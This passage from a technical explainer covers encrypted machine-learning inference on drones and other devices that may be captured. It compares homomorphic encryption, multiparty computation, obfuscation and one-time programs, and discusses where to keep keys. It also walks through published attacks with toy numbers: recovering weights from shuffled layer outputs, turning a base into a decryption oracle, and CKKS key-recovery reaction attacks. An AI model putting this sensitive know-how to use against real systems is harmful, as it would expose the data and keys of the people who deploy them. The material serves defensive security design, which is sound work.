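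| ResNet-20 | 0.024 s | 6.9 s | 1.7 s |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 s | 16 s | 164 s (estimate) |
| BERT-Base | 2.3 s | 34 s | 149 s (estimate) |

Raising the bandwidth to 50 gigabytes per second left the long-distance times for both ResNets unchanged and cut BERT-Base's time by about a second. Over long distances, HE is faster on the smallest network but slower on the larger ones, because its computing time grows much faster than the number of rounds.

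### Heartbeats, molecules and sentences

On small boards, computing takes about as long as communicating. Trieu and colleagues also ran their heartbeat classifiers under MPC, with the edge server as one party and edge devices as the others. With three parties and a 500-megabit-per-second link, AlexNet took 11.4 seconds for inference and 9.6 seconds for communication per heartbeat. The total was 21 seconds, compared with 669 seconds for encryption and inference under HE, but queueing behind other users in the simulation raised the MPC total to 77 seconds. Doubling the bandwidth to 500 megabits per second cut AlexNet's response time by about 30 percent.

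The 11.4 seconds is about 195 times as long as AlexNet takes on unencrypted data. Much of this slowdown probably comes from the CrypTen software library. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured a slowdown of roughly 50 to 200 times in CrypTen even with a single party and no network.

The smaller LeNet-5 was much faster. With two parties and a 250-megabit link, its simulated response time averaged 0.7 seconds for 30 users and 1.2 seconds for 70. A monitor that has to check every heartbeat within a second could therefore use it if the system were not too busy. HE took at least 40 times as long as that limit.

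GPUs make the computing faster, but the published times are averages over batches, which understate the wait for a single input. Pentyala and colleagues' network predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to a protein. On two servers with H100s, it averaged 9.2 milliseconds per prediction in batches of 64, or about 0.6 seconds per batch. In their tests on slower GPUs, computing each batch took between 0.77 and 0.92 seconds, whether it held 16 inputs or 1,024, so one urgent input would probably take nearly as long as a full batch. The network is small, with 800,000 weights, and only the drug is secret. If the protein and the weights were secret too, the servers would need 90 rounds instead of 37, and each would send 41.5 megabytes per prediction instead of 0.5.

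*FuseFSS* (2026) reports that BERT-Base took 1.15 seconds to process a single 128-token input on two workstation GPUs, one for each party. The fastest HE result for the same model was 4.94 seconds on eight H100s.

Function secret sharing also needs a lot of storage, because its keys, like triples, work only once. Huang and colleagues report that the keys for each picture take up about 0.2 gigabytes for ResNet-20 and 10 gigabytes for ResNet-50. If a drone were one of the parties, a 64-gigabyte memory card would hold enough keys for about 320 pictures with ResNet-20, which would last about 32 seconds at ten frames per second.

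### Two servers on the ground

The drone can leave the computation to two servers on the ground. It splits each frame into two shares, sends one to each server, and adds the two shares of the answer they return. The servers exchange all the messages for the activations over their own fast network.

A 32-by-32-pixel color picture contains 3,072 numbers. Sending a 64-bit share of each number to each of two servers takes 0.39 megabits, or 0.39 seconds over the slow 1-megabit-per-second radio. ResNet-20 adds 0.024 seconds, for a total of about 0.42 seconds, just inside the half-second limit for the branch. Under HE, the same picture took about 0.635 seconds even with a radio a hundred times faster.

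The picture is still too coarse to show a branch. A 224-pixel picture for ResNet-50 would require sending 19 megabits, which would take 0.19 seconds at 100 megabits per second, and the servers would take another second to process it. Newer GPUs might bring the total time under the limit, but the dealer would also have to supply 10 gigabytes of keys for every picture.

The larger difficulty is that anybody who controls both servers can add up the shares and see the picture, so the servers should belong to organizations that will not cooperate against the drone's owner. They should also be close together. Huang and colleagues regard this combination as unrealistic in most deployments, and treat their local-network results as an optimistic reference point. An operator that owns both servers still gains some protection, because an intruder has to break into both.

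### When the link fails

Under HE, the evaluator needs a link only to receive the input and return the result. If jamming cuts the link in between, the evaluator can keep computing and deliver the result late. MPC parties would stop at the next activation function, and with additive shares none of them can finish without the others.

Even light interference can delay a calculation that needs many messages. If 50 rounds require 100 messages and each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, the chance of losing at least one is 63 percent. The calculation then pauses until the sender detects the loss and resends the message.

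Designers can use a different kind of sharing that still works when some computers are missing. With five computers, for example, any three could finish the calculation. But a captor would then need only three shares, instead of all five, to recover the data.

### Letting the client do the activations

*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes Safhire, a system that avoids both bootstrapping and comparisons on shares. The server computes each linear layer on ciphertexts and sends the result to the client. The client decrypts it, applies an exact ReLU, re-encrypts the result and returns it for the next layer. The client has to stay online throughout, although it can resume after a short disconnection.

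On one CPU thread, Safhire took 114 seconds for ResNet-20, including communication, while the Orion software took 866.5 seconds with everything encrypted. On an A100 GPU, Safhire took 25.7 seconds, with 11.3 seconds spent on computing and 14.4 on transferring 18 megabytes over a 10-megabit-per-second link. But Cerium took 1.05 seconds on the same type of GPU, without revealing any intermediate values to the client. Safhire's speed advantage depends on which HE software it is compared with.

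The server sees only ciphertexts, but the client sees the output of every layer, which can reveal the weights. A client that submits a 1 for one input and 0 for all the others gets back the weights attached to that input, plus any bias. To prevent this, Safhire's server puts each layer's outputs in a secret order before returning them. ReLU is applied to each number separately, so the client can compute it on the shuffled outputs, and the server restores the order afterwards.

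Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, showed that shuffling protects the weights much less than its designers hoped. If the weights for one input are (2, −1, 4), the client might receive (4, 2, −1) with a little noise. Rounding removes the noise and gives the client all three values, though not their positions. They used 5,712 queries to recover the exact values in all 21 linear layers of a ResNet-20.

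Biswas and colleagues argued that the noise and the shuffling together gave the model a formal privacy guarantee if there was enough noise. Kim and Lee point out that noise small enough for the client to decrypt correctly is also small enough to remove by rounding. With noise at 100 times that limit, they could still identify which of 20 trained networks the server was running. At 1,000 times the limit, identification failed, but the network's accuracy also fell from 82 to 59 percent.

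The values let an attacker recognize a model, trace it to the one it was fine-tuned from, and train an imitation that is up to 3.1 percentage points more accurate, but they are not by themselves a working copy of the network. A captor with a working drone is well placed to try this, because Safhire accepts any input from a client. Safhire changes the shuffling for every picture, and Kim and Lee estimate that the widest layer then takes about 5,400 queries. At 25.7 seconds per picture, that would take 39 hours, and the operator might notice the loss and disconnect the drone in that time.

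### Running the first layers on the device

In split inference, the device runs the early layers and sends the intermediate numbers to a server. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the server may be able to reconstruct the picture from these numbers if they are unencrypted. Li and colleagues therefore encrypt them with HE, so the nearby server and the cloud handle only ciphertexts. Their best split was 12.9 times faster than running the whole network under HE in the cloud, but it still averaged 17 minutes per picture.

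This design moves the risk of exposure from the servers to the device, which holds the picture, the secret key and the early layers' weights unencrypted. Each extra layer on the device reduces the encrypted computation but gives a captor more of the model. Li and colleagues let the model's owner limit the share of the weights stored on the device. They assume the device is in a trusted place, so the limit protects the owner against the device's legitimate user as much as against a thief.

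### A key for one result

Functional encryption could let a drone act on a result without being able to decrypt the data behind it. For example, to hide the numbers 3 and 5, a client adds the secret masks 40 and 17 and publishes the results, 43 and 22. It gives the drone the weights (2, 1) and a matching key, 2·40 + 17 = 97. The drone computes 2·43 + 22 − 97 = 11, which is the weighted sum 2·3 + 5, without learning the 3 or the 5.

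In this toy scheme, the client needs new masks and a new key for each message, whereas in a real scheme one key works on every ciphertext. Practical schemes handle weighted sums and quadratic functions, which are enough for only very small networks. Dufour-Sans, Gay and Pointcheval (*Reading in the Dark*, 2018) classified encrypted 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits with 97.5 percent accuracy, and encryption and decryption took a few seconds. Ryffel and colleagues (2019) encrypted only the first, quadratic part of a network and ran the rest on the unencrypted output. Schemes for arbitrary functions exist, but they are far too slow for an object detector.

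A captor who finds the key can compute the same function on every ciphertext they obtain, including old recordings. They also get the function's weights, which these schemes do not hide. Several keys together can reveal the data itself. With a second key for the weights (1, 1), the drone in the example could compute the sum of the two numbers, 8, and then solve for the numbers themselves, 3 and 5. Similarly, 784 independent weighted sums would reveal every pixel of a 784-pixel digit, so a key for a wide first layer may reveal the whole picture.

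### Capturing one of the parties

Someone who captures an MPC participant gets its shares, its inputs and any output it receives. In Trieu and colleagues' system, the edge server keeps the readable weights and gives the devices only shares of them, so someone who captures one device cannot reconstruct the model. They do get the sensor readings the device collected and any predictions it was allowed to receive.

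The drone that sends shares to two ground servers exposes even less. It holds the current frame and the latest answer, but no weights and no secret key that decrypts earlier frames. However, unless the operator changes its radio keys often, a captor who recorded both transmissions could use those keys to decrypt them and add the shares to recover earlier frames.

Shares that stay the same for months are riskier, because a captor might take one device in March and another in June. The parties can refresh the shares by adding a random number to one and subtracting it from the other. For example, if the random number is 100, 731 and 271 become 831 and 171, which still add up to 2 modulo 1000. The old 731 and the new 171 add up to 902, so a captor who holds those two shares can't recover the 2 by adding them.

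A captor can also keep the device running and send false messages. If the captor adds 5 to the device's share of a result, the result changes by 5, and CrypTen's standard protocol has no check to detect this. Its guarantee covers one corrupted party that still follows the protocol. Protocols with stronger guarantees add such checks, which require more computing and communication.

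## Which keys does an encrypted inference system have, and who must hold them?

Whoever acts on a result has to be able to read it, so a device that acts alone must carry the key that decrypts its results. The other keys either would be less damaging if captured or can be kept elsewhere.

| Key | Purpose | Who needs it | What a captor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HE public key | Encrypting inputs | Any device that collects data | Encrypt false data, but read nothing |
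| HE secret key | Decrypting results | Whoever acts on the results | Read every input and result encrypted under it |
| Evaluation keys | Computing on ciphertexts | The evaluator | Compute, but read nothing |
| Storage key | Unlocking weights stored under ordinary encryption | A computer that runs the model unencrypted | Copy the model |
| Log public key | Encrypting stored records | The device | Add false records, but read nothing |
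| Log secret key | Reading stored records | Whoever analyses them later | Read all the records |
| Link keys | Protecting radio traffic | Both ends of the link | Read and forge traffic |

In HE, the same key normally decrypts both inputs and results, so a drone that can decrypt the label "truck" can also decrypt the frame it came from. To multiply encrypted weights by encrypted inputs, the evaluator usually needs both under one key, so anyone who can decrypt the results can decrypt the weights too.

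The data owner generates the evaluation keys from the secret key, as *KeyMemRT Compiler and Runtime* (2026) explains, so only someone who has the secret key can make them. If the drone only encrypts, the base can generate them before the flight and keep the secret key at the base. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes this arrangement for several people who encrypt with one public key, where a single private key decrypts. It also describes a symmetric version, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. A device that halves its upload by encrypting with the secret key is using the symmetric version, so a captor who finds the key can read everything the device has sent under it.

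*MOZAIK* (2026), a platform for analysing data from connected sensors, shows how the keys work together. In its MPC mode, each sensor encrypts its readings with an ordinary symmetric key. To request an analysis, the owner splits that key into three shares and encrypts each share for a different server. The servers decrypt the readings jointly without any server seeing the data, and only the owner can decrypt the result. Each encrypted share is tied to the readings, analysis and servers the owner chose and, in continuous use, to a start and end time, so an honest server refuses any other job.

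These precautions protect the owner from someone who breaks into the central storage, but not from someone who takes the sensor and extracts its key. That person can decrypt every stored reading since the key last changed, and the design requires a new key only when the counter that numbers the readings runs out.

### Why a device that acts alone gives away the use of its model

Take the drone that has lost its radio link and steers by what it sees.

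1. Its motors respond only to readable commands, so something aboard has to produce the result in readable form.
2. No other machine can help. Everything that turns a picture into a command is therefore aboard: the camera, the model in some form, and any key needed along the way.
3. A captor has whatever is aboard.
4. The captor can show the camera any picture and watch what the drone does.

The captor can therefore at least use the model without breaking the encryption, whichever kind the designer chose. If they can also read the HE secret key out of memory, they can decrypt the weights.

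Someone who can run a model can sometimes recover all of it from its outputs. The linear flight controller multiplies twelve readings by a table of 48 gains. If a captor sets one reading to 1 and the others to 0, the four motor commands equal four of the gains. Twelve such tests, one for each reading, reveal the whole table, so no encryption could keep it secret. Neural networks are harder to copy, but Trieu and colleagues conclude that HE and MPC, which protect the inputs and weights during inference, need separate controls on the outputs to resist copying.

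Even if a captor can use the model, encryption can still protect earlier frames, the model's weights and anything belonging to the other thirty-nine drones. To prevent the captor from using the model as well, a designer can try locking the key in tamper-resistant hardware, or leave decryption to another machine, in which case the drone can no longer act alone. Theorists have also looked for software that hides its workings from the person running it, and for programs that stop working after a set number of runs.

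### Hiding the program

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand it. Under the strongest definition, "virtual black box" obfuscation, anything somebody could work out from the code they could also work out by running the program and looking at its outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

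Their proof uses a pair of contrived programs. Program C contains a long random password and a long random answer. It outputs the answer when it receives the password, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on the same password, and outputs 1 if that program returns the right answer. Somebody who can only run C will never guess the password, so C looks like a program that always outputs 0. But somebody who has C's code, however scrambled, can feed it to D and get a 1. The code therefore reveals something that running the programs would not. The full proof merges C and D into one program.

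An object detector is very different from C and D, so the theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating one this well. But someone who captured even a perfectly obfuscated detector could still use it to detect trucks as often as they liked.

Perfect obfuscation would still help protect old recordings. A single obfuscated program could decrypt a frame, run the detector and output only the label. A captor could use it to label any encrypted frames they had recorded, but could not extract the key and view the frames.

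A weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs have the same size and behaviour, nobody can tell which of them a piece of obfuscated code came from. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged, and the obfuscated code would not reveal which order the designer had used. It might still reveal the weights, because the guarantee is only that it reveals no more than any other program of the same size and behaviour would. Cryptographers know how to build such obfuscators, but they are far too slow for a network with millions of weights.

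### Programs that run only once

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *One-Time Programs*, proposed programs that work on a single input, chosen by the user, and then "self destruct". A *k*-time program allows *k* inputs. A talk abstract published by Microsoft (2008) notes that an obfuscated program has no such limit, and suggests using one-time programs for subway tokens and for temporarily lending someone a cryptographic ability.

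*Quantum one-time programs* (2012) notes that software alone cannot enforce the limit, because the user can copy it and run the copy. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assumed a simple hardware device called a one-time memory. It stores two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. When the user asks for one, the memory outputs it and destroys itself.

Suppose the program computes the AND of two bits. The base picks two random keys for each input bit and two for the output, one for 0 and one for 1. For each of the four rows of the AND table, it then locks the row's output key with the matching pair of input keys. A user with the input (1, 0) takes the 1 key from the first memory and the 0 key from the second. These open one row, which contains the output key for 0. The other three rows stay locked, because each needs a key that no longer exists. In a larger program, the output key from one gate helps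 to open the next. Cryptographers call the locked tables a garbled circuit.

The base can be offline while the program runs, according to *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019). The paper also calls "one-time" a slight misnomer, because the user can repeat the run with the same input any number of times. A captor could rerun the program on the last picture but not on a new one.

An object detector would be a very large one-time program. A 32-by-32-pixel color picture has 3,072 values of eight bits each, so every picture would use up 24,576 one-time memories. The locked tables are an even bigger problem. If each of ResNet-20's 41 million multiplications takes at least 64 AND gates on eight-bit numbers, and each gate's table takes 32 bytes, one picture needs

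41,000,000 × 64 × 32 bytes ≈ 84 gigabytes.

The next picture needs a new set of tables, because reusing the old ones with a second input would release both keys for some of the bits.

Even with unlimited storage, the limit on runs would do little to protect a drone that processes video. At ten frames per second, an hour's flight requires 36,000 runs. If the drone crashes after ten minutes, its captor has 30,000 left. One-time programs make more sense for a device that makes very few decisions, such as one that opens a sealed set of orders once.

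One-time programs also lack the hardware they need. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, gives this as the likely reason nobody uses them, and describes an attempt to build them from components already in phones and cloud services. A one-time memory must be tamper-proof, and *Non-Interactive Oblivious Transfer and One-Time Programs from Noisy Quantum Storage* (2024) calls such hardware notoriously difficult to design.

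Quantum states are an alternative because nobody can copy an unknown one. But *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) describes a simple attack in which the user runs the program, measures only the output, reverses the computation, and starts again with another input. This works if the input fully determines the output, because the measurement then barely disturbs the state. Liu, Raizes and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications*, extend one-time programs to programs with a memory and a limited number of runs. One example is a powerful AI model that the user would run locally, without a server to count the runs. Their proof relies on an idealized form of obfuscation. They also note that an earlier guarantee of this kind is meaningful only for functions with highly random outputs. That guarantee might suit a chatbot that picks its words partly at random,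 but not a detector that always gives the same label for the same picture.

### Four places for the secret key

With no software escape available, the operator has to decide where the HE secret key should be. (Dividing it among several holders, none of whom can decrypt alone, is also possible, as *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes.)

| Place | What a captor gets | What stops without a link |
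| --- | --- | --- |
| On the device | All data under that key that they can obtain, and the use of any model aboard | Nothing if the model is aboard; all inference if it is on a server |
| Only at the base | The public key and any frame not yet erased | Acting on results and reading back old records |
| In a separate sensor or actuator | Nothing readable from the main computer alone; as much as in the first row if they also get the part with the key | Nothing, as long as the parts can reach one another |
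| Entered by an operator at the start | As much as in the first row if the device is running; only ciphertexts if it has lost power | Nothing until the device restarts, which needs the operator |

When the device keeps the key, as in Li and colleagues' system, the data stays secret even if the nearby server and the cloud pool all the information they have. But the device then has to be safe. The 2024 survey *Privacy-Preserving State Estimation in the Presence of Eavesdroppers* advises keeping secret keys in fully trusted devices, which would rule out a drone over hostile ground.

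Keeping the decryption key at the base suits a device that only collects data. A wildlife camera or a heart monitor can encrypt each recording, erase the original and keep working for weeks without a connection. If nobody needs to compute on the recordings while they are encrypted, ordinary public-key encryption does the same job and produces far smaller files.

Encrypted control systems often put the decryption key in the actuator, the part that moves something. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption Based Secure Feedback Control for Physical Systems* (2019) uses schemes with a public key for encrypting, which anyone can have, and a private key for decrypting. Suppose a patient wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and a phone calculates the dose. The sensor encrypts its readings with the public key, the phone computes on ciphertexts, and only the pump can decrypt the dose. A thief who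 takes the phone can read neither the glucose levels nor the doses. *Dynamic controller that operates over homomorphically encrypted data for infinite time horizon* (2019) also allows the controller's gains to be encrypted, which can keep the phone's program secret too, though each multiplication introduces a small error.

Anyone who recovers a crashed drone gets both its motors and its computer, so this separation protects the drone more against malicious code than against a captor. It also adds delay. In the survey's example, a drone must issue a command every millisecond, but its encryption takes ten milliseconds.

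An operator can instead enter the key at launch, so that it exists only in working memory. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) describes a similar design for small companies' cloud files. A password protects the stored secret key, so an attacker has to guess the password or copy the key from memory while the system is running. The paper leaves the second attack out of its threat model because the attacker would need control of the company's own trusted machines. However, copying the key from memory is the most likely attack on a drone that comes down with its battery connected.

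The password needs to be strong, because a captor can copy the storage and guess passwords on other computers. A six-digit code has a million possibilities. If the software deliberately takes one second per guess, one computer can try them all in 11.6 days, and a hundred computers need less than three hours. A random key on a plug-in token avoids this problem, provided the operator removes the token before launch, but the device then cannot restart on its own after a brief power failure.

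### Protecting yesterday's data

One way to keep a captor who finds the device's current key from reading earlier records is to encrypt them to the base's public key, whose secret half has never been aboard. The device generates a new data key for each record, encrypts the record with it, encrypts the data key with the base's public key, and erases the unencrypted copies of both. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* uses the same construction for files. A leaked data key exposes only one file, but a leak of the recipient's secret key exposes all of them. Replacing the recipient's keys from time to time limits that loss and doesn't require changing the old files.

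The device cannot read these records either. If it needs a key that both encrypts and decrypts, for example to exchange messages with the base, it can regularly replace the key with the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse:

*K*₂ = *H*(*K*₁), *K*₃ = *H*(*K*₂), and so on.

A toy version of *H* squares the key and keeps the last three digits. If Monday's key is 37, Tuesday's is 369 (from 1,369) and Wednesday's is 161 (from 136,161). Someone who captures the device on Tuesday finds 369 and can calculate 161, but they cannot tell whether Monday's key was 37, 213 or one of six other numbers. Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256 and keys far too long to guess. The base keeps a copy of the first key and can calculate all the others.

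The chain protects only messages sent before the capture. Someone who captures the device on Tuesday can also read Wednesday's messages, until the base notices the loss or the two ends agree on a new key that does not depend on the old one. The device must also actually erase each old key. This requires care on flash memory, because the storage controller often writes the new key to a different place and leaves the old one behind for a while.

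Changing an HE key involves more data, because every new secret key needs new evaluation keys. For the 128-neuron layer, these took up about 450 megabytes, which would take an hour to upload at 1 megabit per second. The base can avoid sending them by radio if it calculates a month of daily keys in advance and loads all 30 sets, about 13.5 gigabytes, onto the server. The drone carries only the current day's key and derives the next one from it. If the drone disappears on day 12, its captor can't decrypt anything from the first 11 days, and the base can delete the remaining sets.

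### One secret key for every user of Bel-0

Belfort's encrypted chatbot, Bel-0, needs far larger evaluation keys, about 45 gigabytes for each secret key. Belfort therefore gave all users of the public preview the same secret key, so that the server stores only one set. It also published the seed, the short number from which the software generates that key, in an appendix to its white paper. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can decrypt it, as Belfort warns.

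In the preview, Belfort has the key, and so does anyone who reads the appendix. The launch statement is therefore wrong about the preview where De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, writes that nobody except the user can decrypt an answer, not even Belfort or its cloud provider. The statement does restrict the preview to test data, and Belfort's *Encrypted chat*, the page where users type their questions, tells them not to submit real sensitive data.

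Computing under a published key takes as long as computing under a private one, so the shared key is no reason to doubt Bel-0's speed. Belfort reports that testers have run the whole system with their own secret and evaluation keys. In later releases, each user or organization will generate a key on its own device and upload the 45 gigabytes once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second. The user will still have to trust the client software, which sees the prompt before encryption and holds the key.

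### Forty drones, one key or forty

Suppose the operator of the forty drones makes the same choice and gives them all one HE secret key. Someone who captures one drone and extracts the key can decrypt every frame and label the fleet has sent under it, if they recorded the radio traffic and can get past the link encryption. To protect later traffic, the operator has to replace the key on all the other drones, some of which may be in the air.

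With forty separate keys, the captor can decrypt only one drone's data. At Bel-0's size, the server would need

40 × 45 gigabytes = 1.8 terabytes

for the evaluation keys. That fits on an ordinary disk, but the server has to load a different set into GPU memory whenever it switches drones. At 10 gigabytes per second, loading one takes 4.5 seconds, nine times the limit for the branch. The server also can't combine frames from different drones in one ciphertext, because all the numbers in a ciphertext are under the same key. A small model has much less of a problem: forty sets for the 128-neuron layer take up only 18 gigabytes.

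If the drones only collect data, the operator can avoid this overhead by having all forty encrypt with the same public key. Sharing that key doesn't help a captor, because the secret key is at the base.

Drones that need to read their results can have separate keys without needing forty full sets of evaluation keys. Each drone encrypts its frames with the base's public key, so the server can run the detector with one set of evaluation keys for the whole fleet. The server then converts the encrypted label so that the drone's own key can decrypt it, which is called proxy re-encryption. The conversion needs one extra key per drone, about 20 megabytes at the sizes used earlier, or 800 megabytes for the fleet. A captor who extracts a drone's key can read the labels sent to that drone but cannot decrypt any frames, including the drone's own.

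The server is the weak point because it holds the conversion keys, each of which is an encryption of the base's secret key under one drone's key. If the captor of a drone also breaks into the server and copies that drone's conversion key, they can decrypt the base's secret key and read the frames of all forty drones. The operator should delete a drone's conversion key as soon as the drone goes missing. Until then, the server must convert only a drone's own labels for it. Otherwise, a captor could send the server other drones' ciphertexts and get them back in a form the captured drone can decrypt.

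## Can decryption be done elsewhere, or divided among several holders?

Both arrangements work as long as the device has a link. A base can decrypt results for a drone by radio, or several drones can each hold part of the key, so that someone who captures one drone finds no usable key aboard. But the captor can use the drone to request decryption until the base or the other drones stop accepting its requests.

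### A base that decrypts on request

Suppose the drone runs an encrypted detector and sends the encrypted label to the base, which decrypts it and returns the readable label over their ordinary encrypted link. The secret key stays at the base, but a captor who can use the drone's radio credentials can use the base as a decryption oracle, a service that decrypts ciphertexts chosen by an attacker.

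The base cannot tell what a ciphertext contains without decrypting it, and anyone can alter a ciphertext. In the toy scheme, whose secret is 5, suppose the captor has recorded the ciphertext (37, 386) from another drone that uses the same public key. It encrypts 2, though the captor doesn't know that. The captor encrypts 3 as (58, 588), adds the two pairs, and sends the base the sum, (95, 974). The base has never seen this ciphertext, so it decrypts it and returns 5. The captor subtracts 3 and learns that the recorded ciphertext encrypts 2.

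A captor can even get the key by sending the pair (900, 0). The base computes 0 − 900·5 = −4500, which is 500 modulo 1000, and returns 5, the secret itself. In *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme*, a post on the OpenFHE library's forum, Svetlana asked whether the library's version of CKKS could resist such attackers. The answer was no, because a single request with the pair (0, 1) returns the whole secret key.

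Returning no result may not be enough to protect the secret. Suppose the labels run from 0 to 3, and the base asks the drone to resend whenever it decrypts anything else. The captor takes (37, 386), adds 300 to the first number, and adds 300 times a guess at the secret to the second. The right guess gives (337, 886), which still decrypts to 2. A guess of 4 gives (337, 586), which decrypts to 9, so the base asks for a resend and the captor learns the guess was wrong.

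In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) test a key's coefficients separately, because nobody can guess a real key whole. They use the public key and some rotation keys to build ciphertexts whose validity depends on one coefficient. With a ring degree of 65,536, they recovered a full CKKS key in about 109,000 requests and 2.4 hours. A key that is mostly zeros, which some systems use to reduce the computation in bootstrapping, took only about 1,800 requests plus some further computation. Bian and colleagues assumed a malicious cloud server, but a captured drone acting as an evaluator carries the same public key and rotation keys.

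Exact schemes have the same weakness. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* describes an attack that recovered a TFHE key with 19,838 requests, using the client's reports of decryption errors together with the timing of the homomorphic operations.

### What the base can do about it

Authentication adds little to each message and keeps strangers out, but a captor with the drone's credentials passes the check.

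A rate limit doesn't depend on the link, because the base counts the requests, but it must be high enough for honest use. If the drone may send ten labels per second, a captor can make 109,000 requests in three hours, or 1,800 in three minutes. At one request per minute, those attacks take 76 days and 30 hours, respectively. No rate limit stops the attack that needs a single request, so the base should also return as little as possible, such as a label from a short list instead of the raw decrypted numbers. If the drone only reports what it sees and needs no answer, the base can return nothing.

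The base can also refuse to decrypt anything except the result of an approved computation. In a design by Chaturvedi and co-authors, the evaluator must attach a short proof that it ran the agreed function honestly, and the result is decrypted only if the proof is valid. The proof adds little traffic to the link, but the drone has to produce it, which usually takes far more work than the computation itself. The proof also has to cover the input. Otherwise, the captor could run the approved detector on an encrypted frame recorded from another drone and have the base decrypt the label. *TFHE, ZHEnith and Nexus* (Ballandras, Bootland and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a sender encrypted an input correctly. If it also proves that the sender knows the contents, a captor cannot produce one for a frame they cannot read.

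Revocation is simple when the base holds the key. Once the operator notices that a drone is lost, the base stops answering it and doesn't have to notify anyone else. If other drones also answer requests, each of them must be notified, and the notices must be signed so that an adversary cannot disable the fleet with forged ones. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, expects military links of kilobits per second and gives 2,420 bytes as the smallest signature under the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. That signature takes about 19 seconds to send at 1 kilobit per second.

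Campbell also proposes credentials that lose privileges over time unless the operator renews them, which works even if nobody notices the capture. The expiry time is hard to choose because Campbell expects drone swarms to be out of contact for minutes to hours and ground sensors for days to weeks. A credential that expires after an hour shuts out a captor quickly, but also any uncaptured sensor that has been out of contact for longer than that.

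### How an honest answer can reveal the key

Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that an attacker can recover a CKKS secret key without altering any ciphertexts, just by seeing some of them and their decrypted results.

CKKS leaves the noise in its results, so it would decrypt (37, 386) to 2.01 instead of 2. Anyone who has both that result and the ciphertext can therefore compute 386 − 201 = 185 and divide by 37 to get the secret, 5. A real key has thousands of coefficients, but one ciphertext provides thousands of equations to solve for them.

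Li and Micciancio recovered keys within seconds from the main open-source libraries of the time, after ordinary computations such as means and variances. The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, but the standard definition of security didn't cover attackers who see decrypted results. In one of their examples, hospitals pool encrypted patient records and an investigator receives a permitted statistic, which may be enough to recover the key and read every record. Someone who captures a drone is in a similar position, because the drone holds both the encrypted result it sent to the base and the base's reply.

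Exact schemes round the noise away, and Li and Micciancio proved that this protects them. But the proof assumes that decryption practically never fails, and fast implementations allow occasional failures, which later attacks exploited. In the toy scheme, the ciphertext (37, 386) has a noise of 1. Adding copies of it together also adds up their noise, so the sum of 51 copies decrypts to 3 instead of 2 (the last digit of 51 × 2 = 102). With a noise of 2, errors would have started at about half as many copies. An attacker who sees when errors begin can therefore work out the noise, and from it the key.

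### Adding noise before release

The usual remedy for CKKS is to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it. If the base adds 0.23 and returns 2.24, the attacker computes 386 − 224 = 162, which is not a multiple of 37. Li, Micciancio and two co-authors proved in 2022 that adding large enough noise makes CKKS secure, according to Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024). OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* also lists rounding as a defence.

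Each extra bit of noise removes a bit of precision. *Threshold-FHE from CKKS* (Stehlé, 2026) states that when several holders share a key, the noise needed is at least 2 to the power λ/2, where λ is the security level in bits. At the usual 128 bits, that is 2⁶⁴, which would make a result with a scale of 2⁴⁰ unreadable. To keep even three decimal digits, the evaluator would have to finish with a scale of about 2⁷⁴, which requires a longer modulus.

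If the answer is only yes or no, the evaluator can compute at low precision and then push the result closer to 1 or 0. Stehlé describes repeatedly replacing *x* with 3*x*² − 2*x*³. A "yes" of 0.9 becomes 0.972 and then 0.998, while a "no" of 0.1 becomes 0.028 and then 0.002. Each step uses up levels, but a drone that only needs to detect whether a truck is present can probably spare a few.

The libraries now offer protection against attacks that use shared results, and OpenFHE has a special mode for this, but users have to set it up correctly. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) reported a lot of confusion about how to do that for a given application. However, according to the forum answer to Svetlana, OpenFHE's CKKS does not resist altered ciphertexts. Bian and colleagues ran their attack on version 6.2.0 of Lattigo, another major library.

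Formal proofs have the same limit. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026), a machine-checked treatment of added noise, assumes the attacker computes only on ciphertexts from a table of honestly produced ones. That assumption fails for someone holding a captured drone, who can send anything.

### Dividing the key among five drones

Threshold decryption needs a set number of key holders to take part, so no single machine has to hold the whole key. The usual way to divide the key is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose any three of five drones should be able to decrypt, and the secret is again 5. The base picks a random quadratic that equals 5 at zero, such as

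*f*(*x*) = 5 + 4*x* + 2*x*²,

and gives each drone the value at its own number. The arithmetic is now modulo 997, a prime, because the method sometimes has to divide.

| Drone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share | 11 | 21 | 35 | 53 | 75 |

Three points determine a quadratic, so any three shares determine its value at zero. Drones 1, 2 and 3 would compute 3·11 − 3·21 + 35 = 5. If drone 2 is missing, drones 1, 3 and 4 would compute 2·11 − 2·35 + 53 = 5. Someone who has captured drones 1 and 2 knows only that the secret is drone 3's share minus 30. Because that share could be any number from 0 to 996, the secret could be too.

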